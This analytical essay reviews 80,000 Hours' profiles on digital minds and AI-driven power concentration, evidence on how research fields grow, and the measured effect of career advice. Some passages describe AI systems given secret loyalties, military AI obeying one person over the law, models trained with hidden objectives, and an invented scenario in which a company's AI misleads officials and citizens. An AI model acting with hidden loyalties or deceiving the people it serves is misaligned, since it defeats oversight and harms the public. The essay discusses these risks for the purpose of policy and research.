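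Birnbaum's reply is weaker on research, because he suspects that later AIs, with better tools, would probably rediscover any fundamental insight that people reach now. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89% of the experts thought digital minds unlikely to arrive before AGI, which would leave time to ask a very capable assistant about the question. Caviola and Saad caution that this answer may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close. Birnbaum also says that people would still have to decide whether to trust the assistant's solution, and that they might need to have done much of the work themselves to judge it. Waiting also does nothing about mistakes people are already making, such as Lemoine's.

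*A crux against AI sentience work for long term future*, a short forum post, argues that any minds mistreated in the near future would probably be a tiny fraction of all the digital minds that ever exist. So people who care mostly about the long run need a reason to think that early mistakes will last. Fenwick offers his factory farming comparison as one, but he puts the chance that good effects will last at no more than 1 in 1,000. The case for acting now is therefore stronger for people who care about systems built in the next few decades for their own sake.

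### Does it get in the way of AI safety?

Fenwick admits that it might. He answers that the world can do more on both problems, that humans are more likely to neglect another group's interests than their own, and that research would also expose false claims to moral status. Those are fair points about society, but they don't help an individual reader choose between the two. The experts in Caviola and Saad reached little agreement on whether the two efforts help or hinder each other. Some expected them to share tools, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings. Others expected conflicts, because monitoring a system or shutting it down might harm it, and because both fields need the same scarce people and money. In a forum comment, Saad predicted real trade-offs if digital minds multiply before anyone has worked out how to align AI. Birnbaum goes further and treats avoiding catastrophe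 as a precondition for any good future for digital minds, which favours safety work for most people who could do either.

Published critics raise objections missing from Fenwick's list. Caviola and Saad cite Carissa Véliz's worry that concern for machines lets the people responsible for algorithmic harms escape accountability, and other authors who want AI's more tangible harms to come first. In a 2026 essay cited in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, urges people to resist AI that hijacks human empathy. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) cites his September warning about model welfare. Fear of misplaced empathy is also half of Fenwick's own case. Fenwick and Suleyman may differ mainly on whether research into AI welfare reduces the confusion or makes it more respectable.

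Deogin, writing from inside the field in *Gideon Futerman's quick takes*, wants less work on whether systems like today's could be sentient and more on how to govern a world where digital minds are the main moral patients. Fenwick's reading list and contacts lean towards the work on sentience.

### What has aged

80,000 Hours has updated parts of the profile. The September 2024 forum version said that few AI companies had roles devoted to the subject. By March 2026 the site named Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, and Eleos AI, a nonprofit that Robert Long launched in October 2024. That version still described 80,000 Hours as "not aware of much dedicated funding", although the audio version adds that interest appears to be growing. In January 2026 Birnbaum guessed that funding was in the low millions and that fewer than 50 people worked on digital minds full time. If he is right,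 the remark about funding needs revising, but the estimate of "a few dozen" people is still about right.

The profile's timeline is more out of date. Fenwick cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at every task by 2047. 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI may arrive within a decade, but the profile still advises newcomers to spend several years preparing. Someone who took that advice when it first appeared would now be two years into their preparation.

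## What does the power concentration profile ask of readers?

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration well above digital minds, but asks less of most readers. Rose Hadshar mainly wants them to understand the danger and avoid making it worse. 80,000 Hours advises most people not to work on the problem directly for now, but thinks anyone well placed to do so is "pretty likely" to find it their best option.

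### Doing without other people

Hadshar argues that anyone planning a large project has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable, and that enough refusals can stop it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said she expected AI to remove the need for so many people, so that a small group could carry out plans most people would find abhorrent.

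Ordinary people would also lose their bargaining power. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and productive. Strikes and taxes would give people little leverage if AI systems did all the valuable work. Meanwhile, the rich could turn money into labour much faster. Today a billionaire has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take the job and coordinate their work. With AI, a billionaire could run more copies of a system, limited by the supply of computing power.

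Earlier technologies shifted power too. The printing press, for example, helped move it from the church to city merchants. Hadshar expects AI to shift it more because AI could replace many kinds of labour at once. Like Fenwick, she cites the survey in which AI researchers estimated that AI would beat people at every task by 2047. The same researchers estimated 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, so their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. But Hadshar thinks AI could automate a large share of work even if it never automates all of it.

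### Three dynamics that feed one another

Hadshar's main example of a power grab is a coup by automated forces. A government might train military systems to obey one official instead of the law. A developer might give them secret loyalties, so that they seem to serve the army while working for one person. A hostile state might hack them. The plotters might not need much of the army, because a small coup can succeed when everyone else believes the outcome is already settled. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

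Economic forces could concentrate power without a coup. Hadshar compares a government funded by AI companies to one funded by oil. On the podcast, she put oil's share of state revenue at roughly 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it had oil money, or perhaps because its share is much lower. If the lower share is the reason, strong institutions might not preserve democracy in a country that drew nearly all its revenue from AI.

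A country or company might also outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country starts with half of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would produce 99% of world output in about 20 years. But it would have to keep its technology from spreading all that time and give up gains from trade, so Hadshar considers this route speculative.

A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* thought Hadshar had missed the most important economic argument, the writer Wei Dai's claim that AGI will drastically increase economies of scale. Hadshar admitted she hadn't considered it, but she had doubts. She thought an economy run by copies of one system might be less inventive and more exposed to a single failure. She also saw no reason why one country would dominate if many had similar AI.

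Most people would want to stop power from becoming concentrated. Hadshar's third dynamic, which she calls "epistemic interference", is that they lose the ability to do so. This could be deliberate, as when a company trains its AI advisers to favour its own interests, or it could happen because events move too fast to follow. Her interviewer cited research finding that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are hard to persuade of false things. Hadshar accepted that things might turn out fine, but she expects the pace of events to force people to rely on AI to filter information, and she worries about journalists and courts as well as the general public. She thinks this dynamic is the least studied of the three and probably couldn't concentrate power on its own.

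The three are more dangerous together. Control of a government makes it easier to get rich and to shape the news, wealth buys political influence, and a confused public can't resist either. In an invented scenario in the profile, a company called Apex AI gains power without having to seize it. Apex holds three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's AI. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse, and citizens' AI assistants tell them the merger is in the national interest.

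### Could people undo it?

Like Stephen Clare in the earlier article on totalitarianism, Hadshar thinks AI could remove the weaknesses that have ended past dictatorships. AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed human workers, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. Even if several powers survived, they might use AI to make permanently binding deals to leave each other alone, if that proves technically possible.

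Hadshar is wary of claims that anything will last forever, and she thinks such a regime would be bad enough to worry about even if it lasted ten years. That weakens the comparison with human extinction, which is irreversible. When her interviewer raised this, she replied that AI-driven power concentration is so much more neglected that it could be a hundredth as important as extinction and still be a competitive choice for one more worker. Under 80,000 Hours' formula, this holds if the two problems are equally solvable and a hundred times as many people work on preventing extinction. If 40 people work on power concentration, 4,000 would have to work on preventing extinction, and she gave no headcount to support that.

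Hadshar is also frank about why she thinks the outcome would be bad. The profile warns of tyranny, of rulers who make their own moral mistakes permanent, and of a world with fewer ways to live. But 80,000 Hours calls these arguments "more brittle" than the intuition that a handful of people shouldn't control the future, and in her forum post Hadshar describes her own reasons as "woolly". Many readers will share the intuition, but relying on it makes it harder to say how much worse this future would be than the other disasters on the list.

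### What the short version left out

The short profile from April 2025 treated the seizure of power as the whole problem, so its remedies were aimed at preventing that. 80,000 Hours wanted AI companies to monitor their own staff's use of models that follow any instruction, outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and armies to require several independent authorisations before an AI system takes extreme action. The profile did not discuss objections, ways the work could go wrong, or career steps. Hadshar added most of the reasons for caution when she broadened it.

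The wider scope changes what a reader might work on. Hadshar suspects that a power grab would often come after a long, messy process, when today's ideas for protecting governments against coups might no longer apply. She disagrees with Tom Davidson, first author of the coups paper, about how central power grabs are, though he also takes the other two dynamics seriously. If she had to pick one area, she would choose protecting people's ability to understand events, because that helps against all three dynamics and other dangers from AI.

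### A top priority that most readers should leave alone

The strong recommendation, the "exploratory" label and the advice to hold back are consistent if a few well-chosen people could do a lot of good but many unsuitable people could do harm.

One reason for holding most people back is that hardly anyone has tested a remedy. Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Hadshar reports in a forum post that some worry about a single ruler and others about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state, and remedies for one threat can worsen the other. On the podcast, she agreed with researchers who call the line between human and AI rule arbitrary, and said she had drawn it to keep the subject manageable. She calls the profile a "waymarker" and warns readers not to take it as a consensus view.

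The second reason is that few jobs exist. The third is the risk of doing harm, and here the advice depends on readers judging themselves accurately. 80,000 Hours tells readers who lack good judgement on the subject, and have nobody to give them feedback, to work on something else. But the people with the worst judgement are probably the least likely to notice this.

Others have been more eager to recruit. A commenter who works at Coefficient Giving wrote under Hadshar's post that the risk seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover. The commenter hoped ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027, but warned that the first 50 would have a rough time. Ten times a few dozen is still only a few hundred, so both views could be right.

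### How the work could backfire

Hadshar worries that some work on power concentration could help the wrong people, since a detailed published account of how to seize power might give someone the idea. On the 80,000 Hours podcast she suggested asking who might learn something new from a piece of writing. She isn't technical, so she is unlikely to think of a technical trick that the head of an AI company has missed, but she might notice something new to the leader of a country with little AI.

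Careless writing could also provoke opposition, both from those who stand to gain from concentrated power and from people who come to see the issue as the other political side's cause. Hadshar places the most hope in a broad coalition, which a partisan fight would make harder to build. More alarmingly, careless writing could set off a scramble in which people who believe that others are about to seize power try to seize it first.

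The last route, which doesn't depend on bad publicity, is that a safeguard might take power from one group and hand it to another. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder, but it can make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly builds in a way to switch off its systems if a government misuses them. An audit for secret loyalties would remove that protection. To use invented figures, since nobody has real ones, a measure that cut the chance of a company takeover from 4% to 2% but raised the chance of a government one from 4% to 7% would do more harm than good.

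Hadshar gives no example of work on this problem backfiring, so the argument rests on plausibility. The danger of shifting power seems the most solid part, because it follows from how the safeguards work. The risk of a scramble is harder to assess. Hadshar points out that AI companies already want to develop AGI first and that the United States already seeks dominance in AI, so a few more articles on the subject may not add much.

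She advises using mild language and working on safeguards such as transparency rather than describing threats in detail. She took her own advice on language when she dropped the word "coups" for what she called a slightly more boring title. "Boring is good," she told the podcast. She added that researchers who need to write freely may not suit the subject.

Funders have adopted some of this caution. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) ruled out partisan projects and asked applicants how others might misuse their work. It also warned that states could use checks on the integrity of AI models to control how companies train them.

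### What readers can do

Keeping the risk in mind matters most for people at AI companies or in AI safety or governance, where a policy with an unrelated aim might accidentally concentrate power. For people who want to do more, the profile suggests four early-stage agendas, and the table gives the difficulty of each.

| Agenda | What the work involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders | People in power may be able to change the law |
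| Alignment audits and systems integrity | Testing models for secret loyalties and securing companies against tampering | May remove a check on governments |
| AI tools for reasoning and coordination | Building tools for fact-checking, forecasting and joint decisions | Plotters could use them too |
| Policies that distribute power over AI | Sharing access to AI and computing power, requiring transparency, protecting whistleblowers | The least clearly defined, and wide access may help people who want to misuse AI |

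Legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues wrote the main paper on law-following AI. Longview Philanthropy describes a hard case for the idea, in which a system receives an order that looks valid but that it expects a court to strike down. The system would be acting on its own prediction of a court ruling if it refused, but if it obeyed, it might carry out the kind of order its training was meant to prevent.

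Auditors could look for secret loyalties by testing a model's behaviour, examining its internal workings or inspecting its training data. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect. 80,000 Hours thinks secret loyalties might still go undetected if a company refuses auditors the access they need, or if nobody outside the leading company has AI good enough to do the checking.

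Readers without a project could fill in Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* form, which offered funding, introductions, calls with experts, visits to its Oxford offices and help with running a project. Forethought was looking for expertise in fields such as national security, information security, machine learning, antitrust and the decline of democracies, and an ability to make progress on poorly defined problems. This describes a well-placed person more clearly than the profile does, but Forethought also encouraged people with no obvious expertise and no concrete idea to apply. The form's deadline was 1 February 2026, and the profile still linked to it in September.

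### Might concentrated power be safer?

The profile includes the argument that concentrating power could reduce other risks. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, great power war would no longer be a danger. If fewer people had access to dangerous technology, there would be fewer chances to make a bioweapon. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation, treaties and better safety techniques could reduce those risks without a dictator, and that the struggle to become the single winner could make everyone more reckless. Some work, such as alignment audits, helps against both human and AI takeover. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether power concentration would increase or reduce the other risks overall.

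People might also live well under such a regime. AI could make everyone rich, and rulers whose position was secure would have less reason to censor or torture. One forum commenter went further, arguing that people stop wanting more personal luxuries long before they own a galaxy, so even a selfish ruler's remaining resources would go to altruistic ends, and that bargaining could prevent the worst suffering with few resources. How well people live would depend a lot on who ends up in charge. Hadshar expects power grabs to favour people with traits such as sadism and a lack of empathy, and 80,000 Hours points out that spite and fanaticism would remain even when repression no longer served a purpose.

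### Too unlikely or too hard?

Power may stay distributed without anyone's help. AI might improve less than expected, or AI research might not speed itself up enough to give one developer a lasting lead. Governments might share out the gains through ordinary taxes and regulation. Fear that an AI system would turn on its owner might deter someone planning a coup. Hadshar concedes that the scenarios with a secret robot army need a very large intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. But she argues that others don't, such as one in which a head of state demands personally loyal military systems from several competing suppliers. When her interviewer objected that armies adopt new technology slowly, Hadshar found that more worrying, because an army with little practice at vetting AI might suddenly have to buy a lot of it in a crisis.

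The opposite objection is that the forces may be too strong. If one developer had sole access to vastly superior AI, everyone else would have little say in what happened next. 80,000 Hours answers that nobody yet knows how strong the forces will be, and that even most powerful people would lose if a single small group took control. When the interviewer asked why those people wouldn't simply stop it, Hadshar said that elites often fail to act on dangers to themselves and might settle for money.

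Hadshar half-joked that the problem is probably somewhere between too easy and too hard, because people call it both. Extra work helps only in that middle case, where power would become concentrated without the work and the work can still prevent it. Her profile gives no probability for that case or for extreme power concentration itself. 80,000 Hours says only that the risk is high enough to be very concerning.

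### The missing ban

A commenter named Michael complained that the profile left out what he considered the best remedy, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that power might become dangerously concentrated even without superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover AGI and start quite soon. That is a reason for a wider ban, but it doesn't explain why the profile omits a ban altogether.

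A better reason might be that enforcing a worldwide ban would itself require a powerful institution. Hadshar similarly fears that international AI projects would put too much power in one body that people would have to design from scratch. Even Keep The Future Human, which argues for developing other kinds of AI but not AGI, treats power concentration as a real concern. Supporters of a ban could reply that a body that only stops people from building something is less dangerous than one that builds it. In September 2026 the profile's list of possible remedies still didn't include a ban.

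## How could a listing help start a research community?

Newcomers to an emerging problem face a shortage of collaborators and support as well as jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. They lack a research community, a group of people who share some questions and can earn a living by working on them. Such a community also needs training for newcomers, regular meetings and places to publish. An article can provide some of this and might prompt others to provide the rest.

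| Need | What a listing can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shared questions | A common vocabulary, a summary of the arguments, links to research agendas | Results that show which questions are worth pursuing |
| Paid work | A signal to funders that other people take the problem seriously | Salaries |
| Training | A reading list and advice on what to study | Supervisors and feedback on drafts |
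| Meetings | Names to contact, and sometimes an introduction | Regular contact between colleagues |
| Places to publish | Some legitimacy for a topic that sounds odd | Editors and referees who know the subject |

Almost everything in the last column costs money or takes years.

### What usually comes first

Funders have tried to start fields many times. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at several attempts for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He picked cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly, and calls his conclusions impressions. The main one is that the obvious methods often work. For an academic field, these include paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. He also mentions popular media, but as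 a way to build an advocacy movement.

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment more systematically studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and clean meat (meat grown from cells). For every year, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present, such as a prototype or a prestigious advocate. They also judged when each field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and experts without relying on a small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years, though one took 5 years and another took 63.

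In the 20 years before a field became independent, it had usually gained funders who would accept failure, a network of researchers and some early prototypes. It didn't seem to need a prestigious advocate or public awareness of the technology, the two factors closest to what a listing offers. For example, *Time* magazine named clean meat among the breakthrough ideas of 2009, but the Dutch government had recently cut funding for it, and Snodin and Kinniment think the field could still have faded away in 2010. They date its independence to 2013, when there were startups, about 30 laboratories and a hamburger that people had tasted on television.

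These findings rest on ten fields that the two of them already knew about or could easily research, and the same person judged both the factors and the date of success for each field. Snodin warns against treating the factors as causes. Digital minds and power concentration also aren't technologies to develop. The nearest thing to a prototype might be a test for sentience that gave sensible answers about animals, or an audit that detected a secret loyalty someone had planted.

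Popular attention may hold a young field back. Muehlhauser looked at cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and at molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both went to the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by keeping them out. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether this slowed either field, since their central claims may be infeasible. Molecular nanotechnology is also one of the two fields that Snodin and Kinniment judged not to be self-sustaining, both of which lacked prototypes and met resistance from mainstream scientists.

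The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross offer a theory that would explain some of this in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005). They think new fields grow much as social movements do, when people organise to change what others in their discipline study, usually against some opposition. Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) sets out four conditions that make such a movement more likely to appear or succeed:

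1. High-status scholars are unhappy with the leading ideas of the day.
2. The movement can get money, jobs and prestige.
3. Its members have places where they can keep meeting potential recruits.
4. They present their ideas in terms that matter to the people they want to win over.

A listing mostly helps with presentation. An adviser's introduction to an expert might help with recruitment, but one introduction isn't sustained contact, and a career adviser's endorsement probably has little influence in a philosophy or politics department. Frickel and Gross drew their conditions from case studies and offered them as a starting point. Frickel told Muehlhauser that we can learn relatively little from such studies about the wider forces that produce a movement. Frickel and Gross also assume that good ideas need champions who build alliances in order to succeed, so their theory isn't independent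 evidence for that claim.

### Recognition without money

The evidence that recognition and growth go together is better for fields that already exist. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, studied 405 scientific prizes and more than 11,000 topics on which the winners had worked. They compared each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had about 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than the comparison topics. Nearly half of those entrants were scientists publishing their first paper.

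A prize is a bit like a listing, because it draws attention to a topic without paying other people to work on it. Jin and colleagues checked whether money explained the growth, using a subset of topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and found that funding for the prizewinning topics was about the same before and after the prize. They still describe the relationship as non-causal, and one reason for caution is that prize committees may favour topics they expect to grow.

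Prizes are only partly comparable to listings, though. Jin and colleagues linked a topic to a prize only if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, so the topic already had journals and probably supervisors. Growth was also larger when the prize belonged to a single discipline, which suggests that scholars pay most attention to recognition from their own colleagues. And a tiny field would gain few people. If a comparable topic drew 20 newcomers a year, a prize-sized boost would add about seven.

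### From reader to researcher

In the simplest case, a student reads a listed profile, studies the subject for several years, finds a supervisor or a grant, and starts publishing. Most readers will drop out along the way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people read a profile closely, 1% prepare to work on the problem, and a tenth of those find a paid position. That makes ten researchers. If half of them would have found the subject anyway, the listing added five. Five people would be a big addition to a field of 40, but a survey of 1,000 readers would probably include none of them.

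The few who get through may find early progress easy. Muehlhauser quotes Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalling that in the early days of law and economics he got tenure for noticing that, in bankruptcy law, a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. But he and his colleagues could apply finished tools from economics to a subject that had hardly used them. People who study power concentration can similarly borrow from research on coups, antitrust and the decline of democracies, while those who study digital minds have to borrow theories of consciousness that experts still dispute.

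Law and economics also had money for training. The Olin Fellows programme supported economics students through law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic positions. That is nearly half, compared with one in a thousand in the invented example, but the programme could choose its fellows and pay them.

Evidence of this route would appear in CVs, application statements, and people's accounts of how they came to the subject. It would appear late, because the newcomers Fenwick describes are supposed to prepare for several years. A researcher who entered the field within months of the profile's publication was probably already moving into it.

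### From reader to funder or founder

One reader with money to give could matter more than hundreds of student readers. Muehlhauser's impression is that $10–20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics in the United States. A single foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Birnbaum guesses that fewer people than that work full time on digital minds. Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but says it's hard to know. The funders were also lucky, because doctors had largely neglected the subject and there was a gap to fill when courts and government commissions wanted advice.

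Muehlhauser also describes a case in which a document changed where donors gave. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on why conservative legal groups in the United States were doing badly. He argued that they should organise by issue instead of by region, compete in universities, and depend less on business. The report circulated among donors, and by the 1990s many conservative foundations had moved their money to groups that worked as he recommended. This is the closest thing to a listing in Muehlhauser's cases. But the foundations already shared Horowitz's goals, so he only had to change their minds about how to reach them, while a listing has to interest a funder in a new problem.

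Rich supporters will be harder to find for some problems than for others. Muehlhauser suspects the biggest reason neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, succeeded was that its policies benefited large companies and their owners. He doubts that the same methods would work as well for ideas that benefit nobody so wealthy. Research on power concentration could lead to restrictions on some of the world's richest companies, and digital minds, if there are any, have no money. The environmental and animal advocacy movements are a more hopeful comparison, since they grew mostly through many small funders and much of their work brought those funders no material benefit.

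Grants and new organisations are the easiest routes to trace, because they have dates and founders often explain their reasons in public. But it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Coefficient Giving both funds and advises 80,000 Hours, so a grant that follows a listing may have come out of the same conversations as the listing.

### Researchers who change topic

A field could also grow by attracting people who already have jobs, and they would bring their own salaries and might supervise students. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, estimates how much extra money it takes to draw scientists to topics further from their earlier work. Myers studied NIH calls for proposals, each of which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He estimated this by measuring how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work and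 looking at who applied.

His own summary for general readers, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimates that a 30% change in direction takes roughly $4 million in expected funding, much more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity to past work mattered far more than the size of the budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had about 100 times the effect on a scientist's decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

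Myers also checked whether the grants changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. The spending may still be worthwhile, because the scientists who apply for these grants appear to be more productive.

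If it is so hard to get scientists to change topics with money, an article that offers none will probably attract only people who already work on something close. For digital minds, those are philosophers of mind and people who study animal sentience, and for power concentration, scholars of coups or antitrust law. But Myers's figures come from biomedical science, where researchers are highly specialised. A philosopher doesn't have to re-equip a laboratory, so switching is presumably easier, although it still takes time and may puzzle colleagues.

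Myers knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. A funder who wanted to build either field could offer one, and a listing might help by showing researchers in nearby fields what they could switch to.

An established academic who took up digital minds would have a long publication record on another subject, followed by a first paper on this one. That pattern is easy to find in publication databases but hard to interpret, because the academic might write one paper on digital minds and go back to animal sentience, or describe old work in new words to suit a funder. A switch also adds little to the full-time totals, since Fenwick suggests that established academics give the topic only part of their time.

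### Reading lists and courses

A profile can also influence people who never open the 80,000 Hours website. A lecturer might assign it, or one of the papers it links to, and a reading group organiser might borrow its outline of the subject. Nobody appears to have tracked how often this has happened with either profile.

Bioethics shows how much an early text can matter. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Teachers needed a textbook, and Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was available. A history by Baker, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, argues that students and hospital ethics committees consequently learned to discuss the subject in the book's terms of autonomy, justice, beneficence and nonmaleficence (doing no harm). A profile that sets out the routes to extreme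 power concentration could similarly shape how people divide up the subject, even if it recruited nobody. But the demand for a bioethics textbook arose because medical schools had decided to teach ethics, and few universities have a similar need for a text on secret loyalties.

Evidence for this route would include dated syllabuses, citations, and the spread of unusual phrases such as Hadshar's "epistemic interference". Surveys would mostly miss this route, because a student who learned about the subject in a seminar would credit the seminar.

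### Was AI safety once in the same position?

80,000 Hours' comparison of its emerging challenges with early AI safety holds up on headcount. Todd has put the number of technical AI safety researchers in 2017 at about 30, and someone who was around the field in 2015 remembers at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI. Both figures are close to the "few dozen" in the two profiles. But AI safety already had some institutions by then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, so a newcomer in 2016 could apply to places that had paid people to think about the subject for years.

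The field then grew a great deal. Stephen McAleese, who counts people organisation by organisation, estimated about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 in governance and other non-technical work, counting part-timers as fractions of a full-time worker. In September 2025 he estimated 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, about 1,100 in total.

Neither total is precise. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* adapted the 2022 count and got ranges of 110 to 552 FTEs for technical work and 36 to 193 for governance. The 2025 list includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. A researcher at a Berkeley centre said the list missed much of the safety work in universities, while one at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of that centre's 25 listed staff should have been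 counted. McAleese also added organisations between the two counts, so part of the rise comes from a more thorough search.

The timing doesn't clearly show that the listing helped the field grow. 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list in 2016, but a *Vox* article still reported only about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020. That was an increase of perhaps 20 people in four years, and most of the growth came later. The effect could have been delayed, since students who read the list in 2016 needed years of training. The later growth could equally reflect what was happening in AI, as language models improved, companies hired safety staff and governments took an interest. Three government bodies created since 2023, in Britain, the European Union and the United States, account for about 135 of the 1,100 people. 80,000 Hours hardly caused governments to create them, though it may have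 helped to staff them.

Funding also arrived at about the same time as the listing. By the middle of 2016, the funder now called Coefficient Giving had made AI risk one of its focus areas, and when Muehlhauser did his research it was considering how to apply lessons from the history of other fields. So 80,000 Hours was recommending the problem just as its future main funder was preparing to build the field.

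The best evidence for the precedent covers the effective altruism movement as a whole. One estimate put the number of its highly engaged members working on AI safety in 2021 at about 450, more than McAleese's count for the entire field a year later. The two figures must be based on different definitions, but together they suggest that the movement supplied a large part of the early workforce. They don't separate the influence of 80,000 Hours from that of the movement's conferences, grants and friendships. Surveys that ask people what influenced them separate these better, but have other problems.

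### Why later growth proves little

Suppose a field has 40 people when a listing appears and 100 two years later. The listing might have drawn all 60 newcomers or none of them. By one estimate, the number of machine learning papers published each year doubles roughly every two years. A field of 40 growing at that rate would reach 80 without any listing, and the other 20 people might have come because of a grant, a news story or a friend.

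AI safety is at the top of the 80,000 Hours list of problems, but the field may have grown no faster than the machine learning research that made it worrying. The number of technical AI safety researchers rose from 30 in 2017 to 600 in 2025, or about 45% a year, while machine learning papers grew by about 41% a year. The curve that McAleese fitted to his own data gives only 21% a year for AI safety, but he assigned each organisation its 2025 staff from the year it opened, which inflates the early numbers and makes growth look slower. The comparison with machine learning is also loose, because it sets a count of people against a count of papers.

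80,000 Hours takes advice from people already working on a problem, so a field can also influence the list. A field that was already about to grow would then be listed first and gain new members afterwards.

The number of researchers counted in a field can rise without anyone changing what they work on. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who had put the label "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles, and in 2025 he found more than 300. Some were new to the subject, but others may have been lawyers and political scientists who added the label to work they were already doing. A listing could speed up this relabeling by giving the subject a name. A field can also grow by drawing people from another, as when someone leaves AI safety for the smaller field of digital minds, and its count doesn't show that loss.

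A proper test would, like the study of prizes, match each listed problem with several that seemed just as promising and were growing at the same rate, but that no adviser had listed. Two listings are far too few for that, and the short entries that came before both profiles make the starting date unclear. Individual histories are more promising, especially if they include something written at the time, such as an application in which a person described their plans before reading the profile.

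## How much do career advisers change what people work on?

Advisers know far more about how many people they reach than about what those people would have done without the advice. 80,000 Hours has been unusually frank about this, and rebuilt its method for measuring its influence after finding that the old one overstated it. No separate figures for digital minds or power concentration had been found by 7 October 2026, so for now the best guide to what a listing can do is the general evidence on career advice.

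### From visits to jobs

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gives these figures for 2024, a year in which it spent about $10.4 million.

| What 80,000 Hours counted | 2024 | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 6.6 million | One person may visit many times |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 562,535 | Heavy advertising helped to bring them in |
| Clicks on vacancies | 961,519 | A click is not an application |
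| Applications for advice calls | 9,444 | Applicants already want help with their careers |
| Advice calls | 1,317 | Staff choose whom to advise |
| Known job-board placements | 142 | Includes volunteer projects and grants |

The number of placements is the closest measure of changed careers, but it could be too low or too high. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number could be up to three times higher, because reports arrive late and many never arrive. But the count doesn't exclude people who would have found the same opening elsewhere.

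80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, on the second half of 2025, reports that a survey of 91 employers about its job board found about 181 further placements. At the 45 employers that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. That's a lot for one website, although these employers presumably advertise there already. The board also sent them more weak candidates than in 2024.

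Reaching more people has been easier than reaching promising ones. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship over two and a half years, and its newsletter list more than tripled between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024. An internal analysis in 2025 found that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the organization wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

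### Placements and recruits

80,000 Hours applies a stricter test to its headhunting service. It ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and knew of 24 placements where the search made some counterfactual difference, or about one for every 20 searches. It describes 15 cases in which an employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom the employer wasn't already considering.

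The service has grown since. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that by August 2026 it had helped to place more than 40 people since the start of 2025, and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter. De Santis also reports that roughly half the people hired for these roles were never in its database of more than 16,000 candidates, so employers evidently find many people without the service.

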